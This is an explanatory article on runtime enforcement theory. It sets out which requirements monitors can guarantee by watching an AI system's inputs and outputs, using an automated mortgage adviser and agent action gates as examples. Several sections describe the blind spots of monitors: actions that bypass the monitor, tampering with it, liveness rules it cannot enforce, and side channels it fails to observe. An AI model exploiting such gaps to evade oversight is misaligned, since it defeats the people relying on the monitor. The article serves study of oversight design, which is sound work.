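# Which values can be guaranteed by monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs, according to runtime enforcement theory

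## What a monitor sees and what it means to guarantee a value

Runtime enforcement theory is the branch of computer science that studies which requirements one program, called the monitor, can impose on another by watching it run and intervening. Firewalls and operating systems routinely do this, as does any application that checks an input value before using it, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) point out in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The theory developed in computer security, where a typical requirement is "send no message after reading a confidential file". It started with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studies monitors that can only halt the program they watch.

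In *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues proposed monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs to check that it adheres to moral values such as fairness or privacy. They argued that people can translate a value into rules about those inputs and outputs, and that a system that follows the rules is guaranteed to adhere to the value. How far that holds depends partly on what the rules require and what the monitor can do, which enforcement theory studies. It also depends on how well the rules represent the value, which is outside the theory.

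### A mortgage adviser and its trace

Take an automated mortgage adviser, the kind of system Aler Tubella and colleagues use as their own example. Customers apply, the adviser grants or refuses the loan, and it sets an interest rate on the loans it grants. A monitor stands between the adviser and the outside world. It has access to what goes in and what comes out, and to nothing else. One morning it records this:

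1. application: customer A, monthly income $4,000, monthly payment $1,000
2. decision: customer A, granted
3. rate: customer A, 3.5%
4. application: customer B, monthly income $4,000, monthly payment $1,100
5. decision: customer B, refused

Each line is an event, which *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) defines broadly as any kind of observation about the system. The events in order make up the trace. Somebody has to choose which events to record and what data they carry, and that choice limits which rules can be checked. If the application event has no field for age, nobody can check a rule about age. The list above gives the order of events but not their times, so nobody can check a rule that the bank must answer within fourteen days until somebody adds timestamps.

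A prefix is the part of a trace up to some moment. Events 1 to 3 form a prefix, and all five events do too, because the adviser will still be running after lunch. A monitor only ever sees a prefix. Theorists still allow traces to be infinite, because a service with no planned end can keep producing events and some requirements apply to the whole run.

A property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks by itself, whatever other traces look like. In the notation of Ligatti and his co-authors, a requirement P on a set of traces Σ is a property when there is some test P̂ on single traces such that

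P(Σ) ⇔ for every trace σ in Σ, P̂(σ).

"Never refuse a customer whose monthly payment would be under 30% of monthly income" is a property, adapted from one of the Umeå group's examples. The trace above violates it at event 5, because $1,100 is 27.5% of $4,000. "Every application eventually gets a decision" is also a property. "Customer B would have got the same answer at a younger age" is not a property, because checking it requires a second trace, in which a younger but otherwise identical B applies. The morning's record contains no such trace. Requirements on several traces taken together are called hyperproperties. Schneider notes that watching a program's steps does not give enough information to predict its future steps or the alternative runs it might have had.

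The adviser breaks the 30% rule when it refuses B at event 5, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A finite prefix after which a property is broken for good is called a bad prefix, and a property is a safety property if every violation of it has a bad prefix. The eventual-decision rule has no bad prefixes, because however long customer C has waited, a decision could still come. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Many requirements combine the two kinds. For example, a bank that wants both rules at once has a requirement that is neither purely safety nor purely liveness.

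### Detecting, preventing and certifying

Guaranteeing a value by monitoring can mean detecting every violation, preventing every violation, or ensuring that the system never attempts one. Each of these places different requirements on the monitor.

Detection is the least demanding kind of guarantee. It is the subject of runtime verification, which Leucker and Schallhart (2008) survey in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. The monitor reads the trace and issues verdicts, typically without intervening in the run. It needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box. Leucker and Schallhart argue for three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A monitor should report "false" only when every possible continuation of the trace would violate the property, and "true" only when every one would satisfy it. For the 30% rule, the verdict on the adviser is inconclusive through events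 1 to 4 and false at event 5. Had the adviser granted B the loan, the verdict would have stayed inconclusive. It could never have become "true", because the next decision could always be a wrongful refusal.

The monitor's verdict on the eventual-decision rule is always inconclusive if the adviser never stops taking applications. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, find this too coarse, because the verdict is the same "don't know" whether everyone has had a decision or C is still waiting. They prefer verdicts that also record whether the property would hold if the run ended now. Such a verdict is more useful to a bank's compliance officer, but it describes only the present and gives no assurance about what will happen later.

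Detection does B little good if the refusal letter has already gone out. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to hold each decision until it has checked it, and act when the check fails. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, say that an enforcing monitor must supply a valid replacement for a bad trace, whereas a verification monitor need only signal the fault. There is usually more than one possible replacement. The monitor could shut the adviser down before the refusal leaves, withhold the refusal and let the adviser carry on with other customers, or turn the refusal into a grant. If it grants the loan, somebody must also supply an interest rate, because the adviser never set one.

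*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Here the monitor can control the adviser's decisions and rates, provided they pass through it on their way out. It can only observe the arrival of an application, because the customer has already applied by the time the monitor registers it.

Certification means showing that the adviser will never commit a violation. Monitoring alone cannot show this, because an adviser that has made a thousand correct decisions could still issue a wrongful refusal on the next one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive when it rings but does not rule out a fire when it is silent. Certifying a system requires information about runs that have not happened. Model checking,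 for instance, gets this information by examining every run of a model of the system, but a bank that bought its adviser from a vendor may not have such a model.

A monitor can prevent violations even where certification is impossible. If every decision passes through the monitor and the monitor works as designed, no wrongful refusal under the 30% rule reaches a customer, whatever the adviser attempts and whether or not anyone understands the adviser. This guarantee applies to the adviser and the monitor together. The adviser alone may be as bad as before, and a decision that bypasses the monitor is not protected.

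### Soundness and transparency

A monitor is sound when what it lets out always satisfies the requirement. That sounds like everything one could want, until one considers a monitor that lets nothing out. It blocks every decision the adviser makes. No wrongful refusal ever reaches a customer, so it is perfectly sound for the 30% rule, and nobody gets a mortgage. Schneider raises the same difficulty in general terms: a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and the strictest policy of all is the one that permits no execution whatever. (The trick works only for prohibitions. Under the eventual-decision rule, a monitor that blocks every decision is itself the violation.)

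The theory therefore also requires the monitor to be transparent, which means it leaves behaviour that already satisfies the requirement unchanged. If the adviser never wrongly refuses anyone, its customers should notice no difference with or without the monitor. Ligatti and his co-authors call a monitor that is both sound and transparent an effective enforcer. They allow the output to differ from the input as long as the two are equivalent for the system in question. A bank might treat a decision letter in a new typeface as equivalent to the old one, but not a letter with a different interest rate. The only restriction that matters is that two traces cannot count as equivalent if one meets the requirement and the other breaks it.

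The usual definition of transparency protects only traces that are entirely compliant. Once the adviser has tried to refuse B, the whole trace counts as a violation, and the definition places no limit on what the monitor does to customers C, D and E. The monitor may shut the adviser down permanently or rewrite all its later decisions, as long as the result obeys the rule. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a policy that every opened file must eventually be closed. If one file is left open at the end, a monitor could delete all the properly opened and closed files as well and still satisfy the definition. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) identifies the same gap and adds a stricter condition, eventual transparency, to narrow it.

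Another response is to measure how often a monitor interferes with compliant behaviour. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that allow, block or replace the actions of language-model agents, meaning AI systems that send emails or move money on a user's behalf. Ray's version of transparency applies step by step, so the gate may not alter any action of a compliant trace when the agent proposes it. A gate that falls short of this has a utility loss, which is the probability that it alters an action given that the action was compliant. Any statistical guarantee about missed violations should be reported with the utility loss because, as Ray notes, a rule that blocks everything can accurately be certified as missing few violations. For the mortgage adviser, the corresponding figure is the share of proper decisions that the monitor holds up or changes.

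### From a value to a norm

Nothing in the morning's trace is labelled "fair". Fairness is a value, and Aler Tubella and colleagues list at least three ways to understand it for mortgages: fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time, so that the bank does not change its policy overnight without warning. A norm is a concrete rule that stands in for a value in a stated context. The 30% rule is a norm meant to serve fairness between bank and customer, on the reasoning that someone who can afford a loan should get it. It does not address the other two kinds of fairness, and a different bank could reasonably choose a different percentage. Someone has to make choices like these before a monitor has anything to check.

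A glass box is a set of norms on a system's inputs and outputs, meant to ensure that a system that follows them adheres to a value. People can check these norms without seeing the system's internals, which is useful when the internals are too complicated to explain or when the owner keeps them closed to protect trade secrets or personal data.

The Umeå group compare this with how societies already use audits, contracts and monitoring to oversee organisations, whose decisions can also be opaque. Secrecy is a real obstacle in lending. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation, that the algorithm alone would not be one, and that a company claiming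 trade secrets must show the protected information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also suggested telling customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. Even a complete record of the customer's own case would not contain this information, which concerns an application nobody made.

Four questions recur whenever someone claims that a monitor guarantees a value.

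1. Does a violation show in finite time? Under "every application eventually gets a decision" it never does. Under "every application gets a decision within fourteen days" it shows as soon as the deadline passes. Availability in computer systems works the same way. If it means only that no user is denied a resource for ever, no finite prefix can show a violation. Schneider contrasts this with a definition that Gligor gave in 1984, which rules out any denial longer than a set maximum waiting time and is therefore a safety property.

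2. Can the monitor prevent it? A monitor with a clock will notice a missed deadline, but if its only power is to withhold the adviser's decisions, it cannot make one appear. For that the bank would have to let it issue decisions of its own.

3. Can the norm's terms be evaluated on the trace? Whether a payment is under 30% of income is arithmetic on two numbers in the application. Whether two customers are "in comparable situations" is undetermined until someone defines it. Ray draws a similar contrast for agents: software can check a cap on total transfers exactly, while "this email contains personal data" needs a judge, a classifier or language model that will sometimes be wrong.

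4. Does the norm capture the value? An adviser could obey the 30% rule without a single lapse, granting every loan the rule covers, and still charge some customers twice the interest of others in the same position. The monitor for the 30% rule would raise no alarm, and it would be working correctly.

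## Monitors that can only stop a system, 1977 to 2000

The simplest enforcing monitor can intervene only by stopping the program it watches. Schneider showed in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. The idea of a safety property dates from 1977 and came from work on proving programs correct before they are run.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport began writing algorithms for several simultaneous processes in 1973 and, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), quickly learned how easy it was to get them wrong. Testing could not show that an algorithm was correct, because the processes can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program terminates and that it is partially correct, meaning that if it starts with proper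 input, it can stop only with the right output. Few of Lamport's algorithms were supposed to stop, so he needed something more general.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport separated them because they need quite different proofs. In his first worked example of safety, two processes share a buffer that holds a fixed number of messages. One process must never add a message when the buffer is full, and the other must never take one when it is empty.

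These were informal descriptions. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied one for liveness along with a slightly different version of safety. They treat every trace as infinite; if a program stops, its last state simply repeats for ever. Write σ[..i] for the first i steps of a trace σ, and αβ for the finite prefix α followed by the continuation β. Then:

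A property is a safety property if and only if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which the property stays broken, however the trace continues.

P is a liveness property ⇔ for every finite prefix α, there is a continuation β such that αβ satisfies P.

The σ[..i] in the safety definition is a bad prefix. The "bad thing" can be anything that happens at an identifiable point. "Decide applications in the order they arrive" is a safety property because the violation happens when the adviser decides a later application while an earlier one is still waiting. The rule does not require the adviser to decide any applications. A "good thing" need not happen at any one point. Alpern and Schneider's example is a process that must make progress infinitely often, which no single event can accomplish. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the one that every trace satisfies.

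Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that once customer C has applied, the mortgage adviser eventually sends C a decision and charges C no fee before then. The safety property is that C is charged no fee before the decision, and its shortest bad prefix is an application from C followed by a fee charged to C. The liveness property is that C eventually gets a decision.

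Alpern and Schneider's general proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The proof can also be written in terms of prefixes, starting with any property P.

1. Let the safety half forbid every trace that has a bad prefix for P, and nothing else.
2. Some traces may break P without ever having a bad prefix. Let the liveness half forbid exactly those.
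3. Between them the two halves forbid every trace that breaks P and no others, so their conjunction is P.
4. The second half really is a liveness property. If a finite prefix α is bad for P, all its continuations have a bad prefix, so the second half does not forbid any of them. If α is not bad, some continuation satisfies P, and the second half does not forbid that one either. Every prefix can therefore be continued in a permitted way.

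For the fee rule, this recipe gives the liveness half "once C has applied, C eventually gets a decision or a bill". A premature bill satisfies this half, which is harmless because the safety half already forbids premature bills.

Such a split does not show whether a monitor can enforce a property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the conjunction of two liveness properties, if the program has at least two different states. The 30% rule from the mortgage example splits into "no wrongful refusal ever happens, or from some point on every event is a grant" and "no wrongful refusal ever happens, or from some point on every event is an application". Each half is a liveness property because any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. But a trace cannot end in only grants and also in only applications, so the two halves together are equivalent to the 30% rule.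 A monitor can enforce that rule by stopping the adviser before a wrongful refusal goes out.

### From security kernels to Schneider's theorem

The first argument connecting this distinction to enforcement was about security kernels. A security kernel is a small, simple component that guarantees the security of a whole system, no matter how the rest of the software behaves. Rushby (1989) asked in *Kernels for Safety?* whether the same design could guarantee properties other than security, and concluded that it can rule out certain faults of commission, where a system does something it should not.

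In *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, Ammann (1994) explains that Rushby's approach works only if the kernel controls every variable in the requirement and the requirement holds after every possible sequence of operations. Ammann then designs such a kernel for traffic lights. It keeps at least one light red for each pair of conflicting directions and prevents a light from turning red until it has been yellow for a set time.

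Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that switched them to flashing when it detected a fault, but the unit applied the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction. If an engineer had set a delay of 6 seconds for a dangerous junction, the unit would still have allowed a change after 5. The kernel stored the engineer's setting, so it could block the early change.

Schneider credits Rushby with concluding that kernels can enforce safety but not liveness, but objects that Rushby's argument was informal and depended on the particular functions that kernels provide. Schneider's own argument covers any monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to violate a policy. By "policy" he means any yes-or-no test on the set of traces the program can produce. He chose this broad definition because the theorem would be circular if "policy" already excluded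 everything a monitor cannot enforce.

*Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, offers some useful policies to try the argument on. *Execution Monitoring* describes a program that reads from and writes to two channels, one secret and one public, and gives three candidate rules:

- no public output after secret input;
- every public output must also be copied to the secret channel;
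- public output does not depend on secret input.

Schneider argues that because a monitor observes only one run, it can enforce only properties, which are policies that can be checked by applying a test P̂ to each trace separately. This excludes the rule that public output must not depend on secret input. Suppose a program reads the secret number 42 and publicly prints 0. The monitor cannot determine whether the 0 depends on the 42, because the trace does not show what the program would print if the secret were 43.

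Next, the monitor cannot base its decisions on what the program will do later. If it lets a finite trace τ out and the program then happens to stop, τ is the complete trace. So if τ fails the test, the monitor has to prevent it, even when a longer version would have passed. A policy that a halting monitor enforces must therefore keep rejecting whatever it has once rejected:

if P̂(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.

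A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce the copying rule. When a program prints 7 publicly, it breaks the rule until it copies the 7, which it could do on the next step. If the monitor allows the 7 to be printed, the program may never make the copy. If the monitor stops the program before it prints the 7, it also stops programs that would have made the copy.

Finally, the monitor must act at some definite moment, so every rejection has to come after finitely many steps:

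if P̂(σ) is false, then there is an i such that P̂(σ[..i]) is false.

Suppose a bank allows the adviser to refuse any finite number of customers but not to go on refusing people for ever. Every finite trace contains finitely many refusals, so it obeys the rule. Only an infinite trace can break the rule, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it should step in.

Together, the last two requirements imply that if a trace breaks the policy, some finite prefix of it already fails the test, and no continuation of that prefix can pass. That prefix is a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property. Conversely, any safety property meets all three requirements. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

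"No public output after secret input" survives. It is nearly the same as Schneider's own running example, "no Send after FileRead", which he enforces with a small machine he calls a security automaton. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and for each state a list of the events it can accept. When an event arrives that the current state cannot accept, the monitor stops the program before the event takes effect. Here it is on a trace of four events:

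| Event | State when it arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Send | no file read | the program sends the message; the state stays the same |
| FileRead | no file read | the program reads the file; the state changes to "file read" |
| Compute | file read | the program continues; the state stays the same |
| Send | file read | the state has no transition for Send, so the monitor stops the program |

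The automaton stores only whether the program has read a file. The content of the last message makes no difference, so the monitor would stop the program even if the message were a lunch invitation.

Schneider considered a milder response than stopping the program, in which the monitor notifies the program that it has attempted a forbidden step and lets it try another. He found that allowing monitors to choose between notifying and stopping would not add any policies to the enforceable class.

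In his example from commerce, a seller may do nothing after a customer pays except provide the service. An automaton can enforce this policy because any other action by the seller after payment is a visible violation. However, the automaton does not guarantee that the customer gets the service. The seller can simply stop, and halting the seller's program would not provide the service either. Like the eventual-decision rule, "service is guaranteed after payment" has no bad prefixes, so it is not a safety property.

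### Safety properties that halting cannot enforce

Schneider's theorem shows that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. It does not show that such a monitor can enforce all of them, and Schneider gave an example of one it cannot enforce.

Gligor's version of availability, which sets a maximum waiting time, is a safety property, but whether a halting monitor can enforce it depends on how the wait is measured. If the limit is 60 seconds and a user has already waited 59, the monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing and the wait exceeds the limit two seconds later. If the limit is 60 execution steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program at the sixtieth step, although the user still does not get the resource.

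Basin and colleagues turned this observation into an exact condition, using their distinction between actions a monitor can control and those it can only observe. Their version of safety requires every violating trace to contain a controllable event after which no continuation can satisfy the policy. They compare two timing rules. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can prevent a violation by blocking any early login. The second requires a delivery within three time units after every request. After a request and three clock ticks, the trace is still acceptable because the delivery could come before the next tick. If the next tick comes first, it violates the rule, and the monitor can't prevent this because it can only observe ticks.

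So a halting monitor can enforce a minimum wait, such as Ammann's yellow light, but not a deadline. A bank could use one to prevent the adviser from issuing a decision within 24 hours of an application, to give the customer time to reconsider. It could not use one to enforce a fourteen-day deadline for decisions, although that rule is just as precise and easy to check.

Like time, the monitor's own intervention can be an obstacle to enforcement. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, corrected the earlier work six years later to account for this. A monitor that can only terminate a program cannot enforce some safety properties, even though their violations are plainly visible. One is "the program never terminates", since intervening would itself break the rule. Another is "the program does X before it terminates". For example, if the mortgage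 adviser must notify all waiting applicants before it shuts down, but starts to shut down without doing so, the monitor can only respond by shutting it down, which also breaks the rule.

Hamlen and colleagues also state Viswanathan's requirement, which Schneider had left implicit, that a computer must be able to carry out the test P̂ on every finite trace. A rule can satisfy the other conditions and still require a test that no algorithm can perform.

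They also describe a case where the monitor detects the violation too late. When a program announces that it has finished with a shared resource, a trusted service may give the resource to another program and cannot take it back. The rule is that such announcements must be true. A monitor can easily detect a program that uses the resource after announcing it has finished, but by then two programs may be using it at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the false announcement when the program makes it. That requires predicting what an arbitrary program will do next, which no algorithm can do in general.

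### What the monitor needs

Even where a halting monitor can enforce a policy in principle, Schneider's guarantee depends on several practical assumptions, including that the monitor has enough memory. His automata may have infinitely many states, and some safety properties need them. If a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, for example, the monitor has to keep a running total that can grow without limit. Schneider did not expect this to matter in practice, because the policies people enforce need little storage. The 30% rule also needs little, since the monitor has to remember only two numbers for each application until the adviser decides it.

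The monitor must also be able to stop the program from producing further events, an assumption that fails for clocks, and it must observe everything relevant. "No Send after FileRead" protects a file only if "Send" covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. Schneider warns that finding them all may take a detailed understanding of the program. This weakens the idea that monitoring works on a complete black box. A bank can treat its adviser's reasoning as a black box, but it needs to know that the adviser has no other way to send refusals.

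Lastly, the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. One way to prevent this is to run the two separately. Schneider also describes prototypes, for Intel processors and for the Java virtual machine, that inserted the monitor's checks into the program's own code. Only the inserted code could access the variables that held the automaton's state, and the program could not jump past the checks. This approach requires trusting the tool that inserts the checks.

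### Combining policies and replacing them

Safety policies are easy to combine. Several halting monitors watching the same program enforce the conjunction of their policies, because the program continues only as long as none of them stops it. A bank could have one monitor for the 30% rule and another for "no interest rate before a grant", and add a third later without redesigning the first two. Schneider recommends building large policies out of small ones, partly because people can understand the small ones. Different components can also enforce different parts of a large policy, so each computer in a network can run only the monitors for its own events.

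Schneider observed that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original. When no monitor can enforce a policy exactly, a monitor may therefore be able to enforce a stricter one instead, though the stricter policy may ban behaviour that the original allows.

A halting monitor cannot enforce "every public output must also be copied to the secret channel", but it can enforce the stricter rule "no public output until the program has made the secret copy". The stricter rule also bans only programs that make the copy afterwards, and a programmer can fix those by swapping two lines. Restrictions on information flow, which compare several runs, can be replaced by a stricter rule too, but the replacement blocks more harmless actions. For example, "No Send after FileRead" prevents a program from sending out the contents of a file it has read, but it also blocks unrelated messages, such as a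 lunch invitation.

Whether a liveness property has a useful substitute depends on whether stopping the program satisfies or violates the property. Hamlen and colleagues mention "the program halts within 100 steps" as a stricter version of "the program eventually halts". They discuss it for an analysis that rejects programs before they run, but a monitor can enforce the same limit by counting steps and stopping the program after 100. The monitor would also stop programs that would have finished at step 101.

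The same approach fails for "every application eventually gets a decision". A bank might try the rule that the adviser must decide each application before it takes ten more. A halting monitor can enforce this rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee every applicant a decision. If the adviser passes over customer C and keeps taking applications, the monitor stops it at the tenth, and C never gets a decision. Any policy that a halting monitor enforces must still accept a permitted run if it is cut short at any point, but a run that ends just after C applies violates the eventual-decision rule. So a halting monitor can guarantee every applicant a decision only by enforcing a policy under which nobody applies. To do better, a monitor would need to issue decisions itself, as an edit automaton can by inserting actions.

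## Monitors that can delay, insert or replace actions, 2002 to 2016

Many practical monitors respond to a violation with something milder than halting the program, such as raising an error or warning the user. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can hold back a program's actions and release them later can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. Computer security researchers had commonly believed that monitors could enforce only safety properties, however they responded to a violation. The liveness guarantee is weaker than it first appears, because the monitor withholds the program's actions until the required event happens but does not make the event happen.

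### Truncation and edit automata

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker began treating monitors as machines that turn one sequence of actions into another. The program produces the input sequence, and the outside world observes only the output. An insertion automaton can add actions, a suppression automaton can drop actions without stopping the program, and an edit automaton can do both.

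Under the 2002 definition, a monitor had to pass on each action of a compliant program as soon as the program attempted it. Bauer and colleagues showed that, under this requirement, an insertion automaton enforces only safety properties if the program might perform any actions in any order. For example, it can't guarantee that a program closes every file it opens. The monitor has to let the program open a file, and if the program then stops without warning, the monitor can't insert the missing "close". If programs announce that they are about to stop, the monitor can close the file at that point. Bauer and colleagues suggest adding these announcements to programs, along with a timeout signal for programs stuck in a loop.

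Three years later, Ligatti and colleagues dropped the requirement to pass actions on immediately. They compared two machines. The first, a truncation automaton, can either accept an action the program attempts or halt the program. It is Schneider's halting monitor in a new notation, and it enforces exactly the safety properties that meet two further conditions. The empty trace must satisfy the property, since otherwise the monitor might have no valid output, and an algorithm must be able to check whether any given finite trace satisfies the property.

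An edit automaton can suppress the attempted action or insert an action into the output while the attempted one waits. Other responses are combinations of these. To let an action through, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses everything from then on. To delay an action, it suppresses the action, lets the program continue as if the action had succeeded, and inserts it later. Databases use the same technique when they record a transaction's intended changes and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

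Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, because an audit could still come after any finite sequence of actions. No truncation automaton can enforce it. The table shows what an edit automaton does if the program is the mortgage adviser. The last column uses a stricter rule, that an audit must follow every grant.

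| The adviser attempts | Output if one audit is enough | Output if every grant needs a later audit |
|---|---|---|
| grant to A | nothing | nothing |
| grant to B | nothing | nothing |
| audit | grant to A, grant to B, audit | grant to A, grant to B, audit |
| grant to C | grant to C | nothing |

The first audit satisfies the original rule permanently, so the monitor releases C's grant immediately, even if nobody ever audits it. A bank would probably prefer the stricter rule, which an edit automaton can also enforce.

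If the adviser never performs an audit, the monitor withholds every grant forever. The output is then the empty trace, which obeys the rule because the rule applies only to a program that does something. The adviser's records show that A and B have their loans, but neither customer has received a letter. So the monitor guarantees that no grant goes out without an audit, but not that there will be an audit or that anyone will get a mortgage.

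The monitor could insert an audit itself, but this would conflict with transparency. In their main results, Ligatti and colleagues require a compliant trace to come out exactly as it went in. The monitor can never rule out that the adviser will perform its own audit after one more grant, and an audit inserted before then would change a compliant trace. If the bank treats compliant traces as equivalent when they differ only by extra audits, the monitor can insert one before each grant.

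### Renewal properties

Ligatti and colleagues describe a whole class of properties that edit automata can enforce by withholding and releasing actions. They call a property P̂ a renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

P̂(σ) ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P̂.

They proved that an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property that meets the same two conditions as before: the empty trace satisfies it, and an algorithm can test finite traces. The monitor stores the actions it has withheld, in order, and releases them whenever the whole trace so far satisfies the property. There are three cases:

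1. If an infinite trace satisfies the property, it has infinitely many compliant prefixes. The monitor therefore keeps releasing actions, and every action eventually goes out unchanged.
2. If an infinite trace violates the property, it has only finitely many compliant prefixes. The output ends with the longest of them.
3. If the program stops, the output is again the longest compliant prefix, which is the whole trace if the program complied.

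Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant trace comply, while a violating trace has only finitely many compliant prefixes, those before its first bad prefix. Some renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness. In one example, a user may collect credentials and then log in, as often as they like, but may never log in as the system's administrator. This is not a safety property, because a trace that ends after the user collects credentials is incomplete but repairable. It is not a liveness property either, because an administrator login is a permanent violation.

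Falcone and colleagues related enforcement to the older safety-progress classification, which sorts properties partly by how often compliant prefixes must occur. Khoury and Hallé point out in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2018) that renewal properties are the same as the response properties in that classification and cover four of its six classes.

Rules that something must eventually stop can fall outside the renewal class. One example is the rule that the adviser may not refuse people for ever. Every finite prefix complies with this rule, so the monitor releases each refusal as it comes. The requirement that a program terminate is outside the class for the same reason.

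An edit automaton can enforce a property outside the renewal class in one case, when the property at some point permits only one continuation. Suppose that once a siren starts, it must sound for ever and nothing else may happen. After the siren starts, the monitor can ignore the program and make the required events happen itself. Ligatti and colleagues think this case adds little in practice, since few rules permit only one continuation.

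### Resources that must eventually be closed

"Every opened resource must eventually be closed" is a liveness property, but an edit automaton can enforce it only if there is a single resource. Write o1 for opening resource 1 and c1 for closing it. Ligatti and colleagues give this trace as a counterexample:

o1; o2; c1; o3; c2; o4; c3; …

The program closes every resource soon after opening it, so the infinite trace complies. But it opens resource 2 (o2) before closing resource 1 (c1), opens resource 3 before closing resource 2, and so on. At least one resource is therefore open at the end of every nonempty finite prefix, so only the empty prefix complies.

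A monitor that waits until every resource is closed will wait forever and block a compliant program. If it releases o1 earlier, the program may stop immediately afterwards, leaving resource 1 open in the output. The monitor cannot insert c1 as a precaution, because the program may still produce the compliant trace above, which the monitor must output unchanged.

The rule "every application eventually gets a decision" has the same structure. Suppose customers A and B apply, A gets a decision, C applies, B gets a decision, and so on. The bank can thus give every customer a decision without ever clearing its queue. An edit automaton therefore cannot enforce this rule while leaving all compliant traces unchanged, even if it could hold back the applications.

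If every run is certain to end, the difficulty disappears, at least formally. The definition of a renewal property restricts only infinite traces, so if all traces are finite, every property is a renewal property. For example, a monitor could hold back a whole day's decisions and release them at closing time if there was one for every customer. This would satisfy the definition, but customers would dislike the wait.

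A deadline is more practical. Bauer and colleagues note that an insertion automaton can enforce many rules that require a program to release a resource by some fixed point, because the monitor can insert the release when that point arrives. Similarly, a monitor with a clock could enforce the fourteen-day rule by deciding any application still open on the last day, but it would need its own way to choose whether to grant or refuse it.

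### Actions that cannot wait

The theory of edit automata assumes that a monitor can hold back any action while the program continues as if the action had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when an action depends on an outside system. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

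The monitor can still block the email, or delay it if the program does not need the reply to continue. For example, it can hold back a mortgage offer until the adviser has recorded its reasons, but not until the customer has accepted, because the customer cannot accept an offer that has not arrived. The same limit applies to language-model agents, many of whose tool calls are irreversible.

Delaying an action causes a similar problem, because the action may have a different effect by the time the monitor releases it. For example, an interest rate that was correct in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon.

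A monitor also cannot insert some actions. Bauer and colleagues describe two parties who have to exchange signed documents. If the first party signs and the second does not, the monitor cannot complete the exchange, because it cannot forge the second party's signature without that party's private key.

### What an algorithm can determine

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with two methods that work before a program runs. Static analysis examines the program and accepts or rejects it. Program rewriting changes the program so that it cannot violate the policy.

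Static analysis can enforce exactly those policies that an algorithm can decide for every program. It cannot enforce "the program never writes to the disk's boot sector", because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will do so. A monitor can enforce this policy by intervening when a program is about to write to the boot sector.

But a monitor also has to work by some algorithm, which limits the policies it can enforce. For any such policy, a search through a program's possible finite traces will eventually find a violation if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. Computer scientists call policies with this feature co-recursively enumerable.

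Earlier work had treated this class as exactly the policies that monitors can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, because a monitor may detect a violation too late or break the policy by intervening. They proposed a narrower class of co-recursively enumerable policies that program rewriting can also enforce. This class also requires that a program comply once the monitor is built into it, and that a program that already complied still behave equivalently.

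Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it cannot. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file were not there. To check this, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with one in which the file is missing. Running both versions side by side does not work, because equivalent runs need not match step by step, and the monitor might wait indefinitely for one to catch up. A rewriter can instead change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. The rewriter does not need to determine whether the program would have reacted to the file, because the change prevents any such reaction and otherwise leaves the program's behavior the same.

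### Blocking, inserting and observing

What a monitor can enforce also depends on whether it can prevent each action or only observe it. Basin and colleagues show that a halting monitor can enforce exactly the policies that meet three conditions. The policy must satisfy their stricter version of safety, which accounts for events the monitor can only observe. The empty trace must comply with the policy, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one.

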